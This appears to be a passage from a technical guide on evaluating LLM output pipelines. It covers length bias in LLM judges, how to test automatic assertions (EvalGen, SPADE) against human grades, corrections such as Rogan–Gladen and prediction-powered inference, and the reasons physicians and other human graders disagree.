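If a judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 60% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter one, its length bias is 25 percentage points. Any team with human comparisons can calculate this bias.

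*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about software code, found very little bias of this kind. Answer length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between LLM and human scores, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 or higher for short, medium and long answers. This shows that length swayed the LLM judges hardly more than it swayed the people, but both could have overrated long answers equally without affecting the gap.

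All these studies used comparisons or quality scores. With pass/fail marks, longer outputs may well fail more often, because they have more room for faults. If each sentence of a product description had a 1% chance of including a customer's complaint, a 10-sentence description would fail 10% of the time and a 20-sentence one 18% of the time.

### Adjusting for length

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction for AlpacaEval. They model the chance that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference answer as

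P(win) = logistic(*A* + *B* + φ × tanh(*d*/*s*)),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). *A* is the model's general advantage over the reference model, and *B* adjusts that advantage for the difficulty of the instruction. The last term is the effect of length: *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less.

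After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, they set the length term to zero and average over all the instructions:

adjusted win rate = average of logistic(*A* + *B*).

Suppose two models are equally good, so *A* + *B* = 0, and φ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference would win 65% of the time, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win 68% of the time. The adjusted win rate is 50% in both cases.

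The correction worked well on the GPT-4 example, narrowing the range between the concise and detailed versions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The main objection is that the correction also removes credit for useful detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But length alone did not help. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original, and so did one filled with broad, unrelated details. If long answers win because they contain more information, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for that information.

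Hu and colleagues would instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This is fairer to detailed answers, but it doesn't show whether the reader wanted the detail. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

That assumption is reasonable for the product pipeline, because its prompt asks for every description to be around 200 words. A team comparing two versions of that prompt can mostly do without the formula, because it can enforce the limit with a program and have graders compare descriptions of similar length. If a pipeline has no stated length, somebody has to decide how much detail the reader needs, because a regression can't determine that.

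### A rule for graders

For the product pipeline, a workable rule would be:

> **Program:** Remove the Markdown symbols and count the words. Fail any description over 300 words, and report the median for the batch.
>
> **Grader:** Mark each sentence you could cut without the shopper losing a fact or a reason to buy. Fail the description for needless material if you mark two or more.

The threshold of two is a starting point to test in the pilot round. As with other automatic results, graders should not see the word count until they have finished grading.

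The team should record the results of the program's length check and the grader's check separately. A 240-word description that includes three promises that the buyer will love the kettle passes the program's check but fails the grader's. If a 310-word description has nothing to cut, it passes the grader's check but exceeds the program's limit, so the developer has to drop a useful fact or raise the limit.

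## Using human grades to test automatic checks

A program can count words without error, but most automatic checks make mistakes. A team can find out how often by running them on outputs that people have already graded and comparing the results. The calculations that follow assume the gold labels are correct, which is never quite true.

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen in this way. For the medical pipeline, it chose two pieces of code, one for the word count and one for the six required items, and an LLM judge to look for personal information. For the product pipeline, it chose an LLM judge to look for negative material and three pieces of code for links, Markdown and the word limit. An output passed only if it passed every check for its pipeline.

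The paper gives rates, and these are the nearest whole counts:

| | Medical pipeline | Product pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs that the checks passed | 51 | 31 |
| Good outputs that the checks wrongly failed | 6 | 20 |
| Bad outputs that the checks caught | 9 | 36 |
| Bad outputs that the checks missed | 18 | 13 |

Three rates describe a set of checks:

- Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the checks also pass, here 0.90 for the medical pipeline and 0.61 for the product pipeline.
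- Specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that the checks also fail, here 0.33 and 0.73. Shankar and colleagues call it coverage.
- The false failure rate is the share of human-passed outputs that the checks wrongly fail, here 0.10 and 0.39. It is one minus sensitivity.

The medical checks miss two-thirds of the bad summaries. One likely reason is that the graders judged the whole summary, while the checks cover only three criteria. None of the three compares the summary with the transcript, so a summary with an invented dose could pass them all.

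The product checks catch far more bad descriptions (36), but they also fail 20 good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how failures are used. If a failure makes the pipeline try again before the customer sees anything, each false failure adds delay and expense, but if failures only go into a daily report, the false ones waste a few minutes of somebody's reading.

Misses are easier to overlook than false failures. When the nine developers in the EvalGen study examined results for outputs they hadn't graded, eight looked at the outputs that each check had failed, and one went through the outputs one by one. The first method reveals false failures but not bad outputs that passed every check.

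### The alignment score

EvalGen combines coverage and the false failure rate (FFR) into an alignment score, which is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR).

For the medical checks, this is 2 × 0.33 × 0.90 / (0.33 + 0.90) = 48%. For the product checks, it is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 66%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a set of checks that passes everything or fails everything scores zero.

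A check that decided by coin toss would score 50%, because it would fail half the bad outputs and half the good ones, making coverage and one minus the false failure rate both 0.5. The medical checks fail 33% of bad summaries and only 10% of good ones, so they distinguish the two better than a coin toss would, yet they score slightly below 50%.

Youden's *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals coverage minus the false failure rate. A check that fails outputs at random has a *J* of 0, and a perfect check has a *J* of 1.

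| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |
| *J* | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

SPADE, the earlier and fully automatic tool, did as well as EvalGen on the medical pipeline but needed more checks, including one for a neutral tone that nobody had asked for. It did much worse on the product pipeline, where its alignment was 54% but its *J* was only 0.10, meaning that it failed bad descriptions only ten percentage points more often than good ones. Shankar and colleagues first tried to limit false failures to 10% in both pipelines, but SPADE could find no acceptable set of checks for the product pipeline until they raised the limit to 40%.

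These rates are rough because they come from so few outputs. The Wilson interval for catching 9 of 27 bad summaries runs from 19% to 52%.

### How SPADE selects a small set

SPADE first has GPT-4 write candidate assertions for each edit in a prompt's history. This produced between 15 and 106 candidates for each of the nine LangChain pipelines. The full set could not be used, because at least one candidate in each pipeline failed every output, either by crashing or by requiring a phrase that no output contained.

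Dropping every candidate check that wrongly fails too many good outputs isn't enough, because false failures add up across the remaining checks. If ten checks each wrongly fail a different 5% of good outputs, together they fail half of them. In the pipeline for outfit ideas, 67 candidates each wrongly failed at most 25% of good outputs, but together they failed 88%.

Shankar and colleagues therefore made SPADE evaluate whole sets. It solves this problem:

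- Minimise the number of assertions selected.
- Catch at least 60% of the bad outputs.
- Wrongly fail at most 25% of the good outputs.

The program uses a table with a row for each graded output and a column for each candidate, showing which outputs each candidate passes. A standard solver then finds the smallest set of candidates that meets both limits. This took less than a second for every pipeline.

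The smallest set of assertions can miss failures that don't appear in the graded sample. Suppose a film note must stay under 200 words and all the graded notes comply. An assertion that enforces the limit catches nothing in the sample, so SPADE drops it, and a later 400-word note will pass.

A second version of SPADE is designed to prevent this using a relation called subsumption. One assertion subsumes another if it fails every output that the other would fail. For example, an assertion that requires a valid list with at least two items subsumes one that only requires a valid list. This version minimises the number of selected assertions plus the number of rejected ones that no selected assertion subsumes, so it tends to keep assertions that might catch failures the others miss. It uses GPT-4 to identify which assertions subsume which. Two of the researchers reviewed GPT-4's answers and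 found that 82% were correct on average.

| Pipeline | Candidates | Smallest set: checks | Coverage | False failures | Set using subsumption: checks | Coverage | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews | 44 | 2 | 63% | 0% | 15 | 88% | 12% |
| Onboarding emails | 24 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 11 | 100% | 0% |
| Outfit ideas | 106 | 3 | 60% | 24% | 40 | 62% | 22% |
| Earnings call summaries | 47 | 4 | 67% | 23% | 26 | 98% | 21% |
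| Lecture summaries | 70 | 1 | 64% | 19% | 24 | 100% | 19% |
| Negotiation strategies | 50 | 2 | 63% | 22% | 17 | 100% | 19% |
| Workout routines | 26 | 2 | 77% | 21% | 8 | 87% | 0% |
| Statistics discussions | 15 | 2 | 94% | 0% | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Twitter threads | 34 | 1 | 88% | 0% | 20 | 100% | 0% |

(For outfit ideas and lecture summaries, the published rates don't fit the paper's own counts of good and bad outputs, so those two rows may contain an error.)

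Simply dropping the worst candidates broke the 25% limit in four of the nine pipelines. The version with subsumption stayed within the limit in all nine and selected about 14% fewer assertions. It is less clear whether the larger sets are worth having. For outfit ideas, 40 assertions caught hardly more faults than three did. The other 37 may catch faults that have not appeared yet, but no test on the existing outputs can measure that.

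### Labels that have already done one job

All the rates in that table come from the labels that SPADE used to choose the assertions. The solver had to reach 60% coverage on those labels, so reaching it is no evidence that the assertions would catch 60% of new bad outputs.

The comparison with EvalGen has the same problem, though mostly on SPADE's side. SPADE received all the labels, 84 or 100 depending on the pipeline, while EvalGen received 16 per pipeline, so the remaining outputs were new to it. EvalGen still did as well or better. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so their knowledge of the test outputs may have influenced its checks.

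Choosing among many candidate checks on a few labels can make a worthless check look good. A check that passes or fails each output by coin toss, tested on eight good and eight bad outputs, has about a 2% chance of catching at least six of the bad ones while wrongly failing at most two of the good ones. Among 50 such checks, there is a 65% chance that at least one does this well. A tool that selected the best-scoring check would then report coverage of at least 75% and a false failure rate of at most 25%, when both rates are really 50%.

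A team should keep its test labels separate from its tuning labels. If it has too few labels to set half aside, it can divide them into five parts, tune on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing once. If someone changes the judge's prompt after reading the test results, those labels have become tuning labels, and the team needs fresh ones to test the new version.

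### What the checks' errors do to a pass rate

Let *θ* be the pass rate that people would find, *s* the checks' sensitivity and *c* their coverage. The checks pass a share *s* of the good outputs and a share 1 − *c* of the bad ones, so they report a pass rate of

*p* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *c*).

In the medical pipeline, people passed 67.9% of the summaries, while the checks would pass about 83% (*p* = 0.679 × 0.90 + 0.321 × 0.67 = 0.826). In the product pipeline, people passed 51%, while the checks would pass about 44% (*p* = 0.51 × 0.61 + 0.49 × 0.27 = 0.443). The checks would therefore put the medical pipeline ahead by 38 percentage points, compared with 17 under human grading.

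The direction of the error depends on the true pass rate as well as on the checks. The missed bad outputs and the false failures cancel out when

*θ* = (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*).

This point is 87% for the medical checks and 41% for the product checks. The checks overrate the pipeline below it and underrate the pipeline above it.

Weak checks also make improvements look smaller. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = *Jθ* + (1 − *c*), so the observed pass rate changes by *J* times the change in the true pass rate. If a better prompt raised the medical pipeline's true pass rate from 68% to 88%, the observed rate would rise by less than five points. A developer could easily conclude that the new prompt had made little difference.

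### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows *s* and *c*, it can solve the same equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the human pass rates for both pipelines:

- Medical: (0.826 + 0.33 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.33 − 1) = 0.156 / 0.23 = 68%
- Product: (0.443 + 0.73 − 1) / (0.61 + 0.73 − 1) = 0.173 / 0.34 = 51%

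The match is guaranteed because *s*, *c* and *p* all describe the same outputs. The correction is useful when the team estimates *s* and *c* on a calibration set that people and the checks have both graded, then applies them to thousands of outputs that only the checks have graded.

The correction becomes unstable for weak checks because it divides by *J*. Dividing by 0.23 multiplies every error in the numerator by more than four, so rounding the medical checks' pass rate from 82.6% to 83% moves the corrected rate from 68% to 70%. If *J* is zero, the checks pass good and bad outputs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from their marks.

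Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. With *n* newly checked outputs and a calibration set of *g* good and *b* bad ones, it is

*θ* + *d* ± (*z*/*J*) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*b* + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*g* ),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and *d* is a small shift:

*d* = 2*z*² × ( *θs*(1 − *s*)/*g* − (1 − *θ*)*c*(1 − *c*)/*b* ).

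Before using either formula, the analyst adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each set of marks used to calculate *s* and *c*, and about two of each to the marks used to calculate *p*. These additions keep the interval sensible in small samples.

The first term under the square root shrinks as the checks mark more outputs. The other two depend only on the human grades, so running the checks on more outputs won't reduce them.

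Lee and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time in simulations with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity and 200 calibration labels. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never did, except at the few pass rates where the errors canceled out.

### How large a calibration set?

Lee and colleagues report that if the same simulated judge passes 30% of a very large set of outputs, about 200 calibration labels bring the interval's length below ten percentage points.

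The example is unusual because the corrected pass rate is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0, which means every output the judge passes is actually bad. The printed formula also gives a longer interval, from 0% to 13%, for 100 good and 100 bad outputs. Getting it below ten percentage points takes nearly 200 of each. In a more typical case, where the judge passes 70% of outputs, the corrected rate is 67%, and 100 labels of each kind give an interval from about 59% to 76%.

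With weaker checks it is much wider. Suppose EvalGen's checks marked 10,000 new outputs in each pipeline and passed the same shares as before:

| | Medical pipeline | Product pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades used | 84 | 100 |
| 95% interval from the human grades alone | 57% to 77% | 41% to 61% |
| 95% interval from the corrected checks | 40% to 100% | 23% to 78% |

In both pipelines, the team would do better to ignore the checks and report the human pass rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and the true pass rate is 50%, the corrected estimate is better than human grades alone only if the judge is at least 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it is better for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven LLM judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval,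 an easier task, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The mix of labels matters too. For a fixed number of grades, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when

*b* ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √( (1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*) ) × *g*.

For the judge that passes 70% of outputs, this means about 85 bad outputs and 115 good ones in a set of 200. They suggest grading ten of each kind first to get rough values for *s* and *c*.

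Nobody knows whether an output is good or bad until someone has graded it. Measuring coverage to within ten points either way can take nearly 100 bad outputs, and if only 10% of outputs are bad, finding that many in a random sample would take nearly 1,000 grades. A sample made up mostly of outputs that failed the checks will leave out most of the bad outputs that passed, so coverage will look too high unless the team weights the results, as it would for a pass rate from a targeted sample.

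### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the average difference between the human marks and the checks' marks on the calibration set. It adds that difference to the checks' pass rate on the new outputs:

PPI estimate = checks' rate on new outputs + (human rate − checks' rate, both on the calibration set).

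For the product pipeline, people passed 51% of the calibration set and the checks passed 44%, so PPI adds 7 points to the checks' pass rate. If the checks passed 52% of 10,000 new descriptions, PPI would estimate a true pass rate of 59%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate instead and adjusts it by a weight *λ*:

estimate = human rate on the calibration set + *λ* × (checks' rate on new outputs − checks' rate on the calibration set).

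With *λ* = 0, the estimate is the human pass rate alone, and with *λ* = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Setting *λ* = 1/*J* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ uses the *λ* that minimises the variance. When there are many new outputs, this value is close to *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J* / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The next table applies all four methods to the same example. The margins are for 95% confidence and use the error rates from the 100 graded descriptions.

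| Method | *λ* | Estimated pass rate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 51% | ±9.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.34 | 54% | ±9.2 |
| PPI | 1 | 59% | ±11.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 | 74% | ±26.8 |

The methods treat the eight-point gap between the checks' two pass rates differently. If the 100 graded descriptions are a random sample from the same pipeline, the gap is due to chance, which is not very unusual for a sample of that size. PPI++ then gives the most precise estimate. But if the pipeline has improved since people graded it, and the checks still make errors at the same rates, the human pass rate is out of date. Rogan–Gladen is then the only one of the four methods that is right on average.

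Even at its best, a weak check adds little. A team could get the PPI++ margin of 9.2 points from about 113 human grades and no checks, so the 10,000 automatic marks add about as much information as 13 more human grades. If the check had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and the true pass rate were 50%, its 10,000 marks would make 100 human grades as informative as about 500.

### Where the 2026 papers disagree

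Chen, Lu and colleagues favour PPI++ in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They prove that, for large samples, ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve with pass/fail marks. In their simulations, when the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

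They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. A width of 0.96 covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The calibration sets contained only 41 to 49 votes, but those votes alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing with any of the three methods.

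Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can have a higher variance but recommend it because they expect the pass rate to differ between the calibration set and the new outputs. Teams often grade a calibration set once and keep it for months. If 75% of the calibration outputs were good but only 50% of the new ones are, then with the judge that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, PPI will estimate 60% on average, while Rogan–Gladen will be close to 50%. Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration set is a random part of the same data and leave such changes to future work. The two papers therefore disagree about which situation evaluators are usually in, not about the mathematics.

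Lee and colleagues' argument depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same when the pass rate changes. This is doubtful while developers are still improving the pipeline. Suppose half the bad outputs are too long and half leak personal information, and the checks catch all of the long ones and 20% of the leaks. Coverage is 60%. If the developers fix the length problem, the remaining bad outputs are all leaks, and coverage falls to 20% even though the checks haven't changed. Developers tend to fix the faults that their checks reveal, so a fall like this is probably common.

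Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the same assumption across models. If a judge's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the answer, a team can measure them once and reuse them for every model it compares, which saves a lot of grading. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true difference was available. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

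| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared calibration, the correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval missed the true value. Shared calibration assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models, but the judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead, and the PPI++ interval also missed the true value.

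Fiedler recommends calculating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* could have been zero. Even so, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration gave Qwen a confident lead in mathematics, while PPI++ with separate calibration sets did not. Sharing a calibration set under PPI++ would not have been a safe way to reduce grading, because the only *λ* that then gives an unbiased answer is 1/*J*, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

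PPI++ with a random calibration set is the best of these methods for a pipeline whose prompt and model are fixed. If the team changes the prompt, it should grade a new sample. Reusing the old error rates would save money, but the team can't tell whether they still hold without new grades.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range based on the calibration set. For the medical checks, that range would allow coverage between roughly 25% and 45%. The restriction introduces some bias but makes the estimate steadier when labels are few. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

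*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether the share of bad outputs is below a set limit, which matters before a release. The test converts the limit into the failure rate that the automatic checks would report at that limit, then lowers this rate to allow for uncertainty about the checks. It is less likely than PPI to approve a pipeline that deserves approval. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows the checks' error rates, which help a team decide whether to use those checks at all.

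The medical checks would not be accurate enough for such a test. Suppose the clinic wants to show that fewer than 25% of summaries are bad. If exactly 25% were bad, the checks would fail 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.25, or about 16%, of summaries. With 84 calibration labels and 10,000 new summaries, allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 9.6%. But the checks wrongly fail 10% of good summaries, so even a pipeline that made no mistakes would probably be rejected.

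## Errors in the human grades

The formulas for testing an automatic check treat every human grade as correct. But graders make mistakes, and two careful graders can disagree without either being wrong. The meaning of "ground truth" therefore depends on the question.

Some grading questions are factual, such as whether a medical summary gives the right dose. The transcript shows the right dose, so a grader who passes a wrong one has made an error even if every other grader passes it too. Others are matters of policy, such as whether a voltage limit counts as a weakness, and the right label is the one that follows the owner's rule. A question such as whether a reply to a grieving patient is warm enough may have no answer beyond what readers think. A gold label on that question records a majority view or somebody's decision, so calling it ground truth is misleading.

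### Which errors more graders can cure

Slips are mistakes that a grader would correct on a second look. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked whether a cited passage supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. Some graders overlooked the supporting text when it came in the middle or at the end of the passage. Others apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic and marked a sentence as supported when the passage didn't support it. Using more graders helps with slips, because the majority usually outvotes a grader who makes one.

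A majority vote does not fix errors that most graders lack the expertise to notice. Suppose an answer recommends a dangerous dose and only three in ten of the available graders know enough to notice. A single grader misses the error 70% of the time. A majority vote of three independent graders misses it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five misses it 84% of the time, so adding graders makes the label more likely to be wrong. Extra graders are more useful if a specialist reviews every output that at least one of them fails. At least one of three graders would notice the dose 66% of the time.

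A faulty rubric is a common cause of shared bias, which affects all graders in the same direction. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health consultations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, for use in Japan. In a case about acute chest pain, the directly translated rubric required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 AI responses met that criterion, but 48 did after the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119. Adding more graders would not have corrected the error, because anyone applying the translated criterion would have failed the correct advice.

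The original English criteria had faults too. In one case about an antidepressant, a response would lose ten points for recommending split doses without consulting the psychiatrist, but gain seven for suggesting split doses. Another criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." More than a third of the problems the Japanese team corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics.

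On questions with no single answer, more graders produce a steadier label but don't remove the disagreement between them. If 60% of all qualified graders would pass an output, a panel of three deciding by majority vote will fail it 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. The larger panel's label is very repeatable, but 40% of qualified graders would still disagree with it.

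### Physicians and a judge on HealthBench

HealthBench includes human grades for testing LLM judges. Physicians marked whether AI responses met criteria such as seeking missing context or referring an emergency. Two to five physicians separately graded each of 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

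*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training medical models, used the set to test Gemma-4-31B as a judge. Gemma's marks scored 0.698 against the physicians' marks, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another.

Both figures are macro F1 scores. For each possible mark, F1 measures how well two graders agree on when to give it:

F1 = 2 × (both gave the mark) / [2 × (both gave it) + (only one gave it)].

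Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. In an invented batch of 100 outputs, two graders both mark 88 as "met", both mark two as "not met" and disagree on ten. F1 is 176/186 = 0.95 for "met" and 4/14 = 0.29 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.62, although the graders agree on 90% of outputs.

The HealthBench totals allow a similar estimate. Of all marks, 77% were "met", and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of judgements. If we treat every judgement as made by two physicians (94% had exactly two), F1 is about 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met". The average is 0.68, close to the published 0.672. The 0.51 means that when one physician decides that a response fails a criterion, a second agrees only about half the time.

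The judge's slightly higher score doesn't show that it is right more often than the physicians. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are sound, and the physicians and the judge pass all of them. The other 20 contain a subtle error, which each physician detects 30% of the time and the judge never detects.

| | Share correct | Agreement with a physician |
|---|---|---|
| A physician | 86% | 91.6% |
| The judge | 80% | 94% |

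The judge agrees with physicians more often because it always gives the most common answer, which is wrong on these 20 responses. When two physicians disagree about one of these responses, the one who noticed the error ends up with lower agreement.

This example is invented, but LLM judges do miss errors that clinicians find. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked their own training data, the LLM judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These samples are small, but the results are a reason not to read 0.698 as a measure of medical accuracy.

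Conversely, a judge might make fewer slips than a physician, and it would then agree with other physicians more often and be right more often. Agreement scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Two ways to compare a judge with physicians

In the Japanese adaptation, two physicians separately graded an AI response to each consultation. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but macro F1 was higher, mainly because about half the Japanese marks were "met", so neither mark was rare.

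Hisada and colleagues then settled the disagreements and tested nine judge configurations against the resulting gold labels. All nine scored between 0.795 and 0.851, higher than the physicians had scored against each other. The higher scores don't establish that the judges grade better than the physicians, because the judges were compared with an adjudicated label and each physician with another individual, who makes slips too.

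Against the same gold labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best judge. This comparison favors the physicians, because the gold labels came partly from their own marks. The physicians agreed with each other 75.6% of the time, and in those cases the gold label normally matched both of them. When they disagreed, it had to match one of them. Their average agreement with the gold labels would therefore be about 75.6% + 24.4%/2 = 87.8% whether or not they were right, and this equals the average of their actual scores.

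A fairer test excludes the grades of the physician being scored from the reference. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 responses. The researchers compared each physician's grades with those the other two agreed on, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. They accepted their automatic grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included the physicians' average. With three physicians, the lower quartile is near the lowest score, so this is a modest standard.

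Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues made a similar comparison with 1,325 pairs of answers that clinicians had ranked on an evaluation platform. They compared both the judge and each clinician with the most common view among the other clinicians. The judge agreed with that view more closely (kappa 0.361) than the clinicians did (0.309), but the clinicians did better on pairs that included an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. Even this method favors the typical opinion, so a clinician who alone noticed a dangerous interaction would score lower.

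### Why the physicians disagreed

Replacing a few careless physicians would have done little to reduce the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians in overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in marks.

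Missing information mattered more. A separate group decision had tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Judgements on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians find it easy to agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear. They have more trouble agreeing when a user has left out their age or medication, because one physician may assume the likely details and another may expect the response to ask for them.

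A fuller case description or a rule stating what graders should assume might supply the missing age, but more graders wouldn't. These tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so most of that variation would remain even with better descriptions.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in marks to the individual case and describe the limit on agreement as largely structural. That figure includes real differences in quality between responses, which should produce different marks, as well as disagreement about the same response. It also includes an unknown number of slips, which can't be counted because no physician graded the same case twice. The paper cites a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline finding. If HealthBench's physicians were nearly as inconsistent,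 a second look would resolve much of the disagreement that appears structural.

### Grading from scratch or editing a model's verdict

Showing graders a model's verdict and letting them correct it can reduce slips. Thakur and colleagues did this in part of their study, which used answers submitted to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Graders trained by NIST, the American standards agency, marked whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partially or not at all. GPT-4o marked the same sentences.

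For 22 topics, people graded from scratch, and 56.0% of their 6,742 marks matched GPT-4o's. For 14 other topics, people saw GPT-4o's mark first and could change it, and 72.1% of their 4,165 marks matched. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.33 for the first set of topics and 0.57 for the second.

The increase may have come from GPT-4o's labels helping graders correct mistakes. For example, a grader who has overlooked a sentence may go back and find it after seeing that GPT-4o marked "full support". The increase could also have come from anchoring, in which people drift towards a suggested answer whether or not it is right, as the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did. Some of it may have neither cause, because the two groups of topics were different and the second may have been easier.

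GPT-4o's marks could have helped the graders correct many real mistakes. An independent grader rechecked 537 of the disagreements from both conditions and, among those from the scratch condition, matched GPT-4o on 51% and the original grader on 31%. If the independent grader was right, GPT-4o had the correct mark in about half the disagreements, or roughly 22% of all the marks. Correcting the original grader's mark in all of those cases would have raised agreement from 56% to 78%, more than the observed increase.

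The pattern of the remaining disagreements fits anchoring better.

| Human mark compared with GPT-4o's | From scratch | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One step apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Two steps apart (none and full) | 7.4% | 7.6% |

The whole increase in agreement came from fewer marks that were one step apart. Cases where graders marked "none" and GPT-4o marked "full" rose from 5.9% to 6.3%, though they should have become rarer if graders had been going back and finding sentences they had overlooked. Graders seem to have accepted GPT-4o's boundaries for partial support but still overruled it when the difference was large. Thakur and colleagues read this more favourably, as graders agreeing with GPT-4o unless it had made a mistake.

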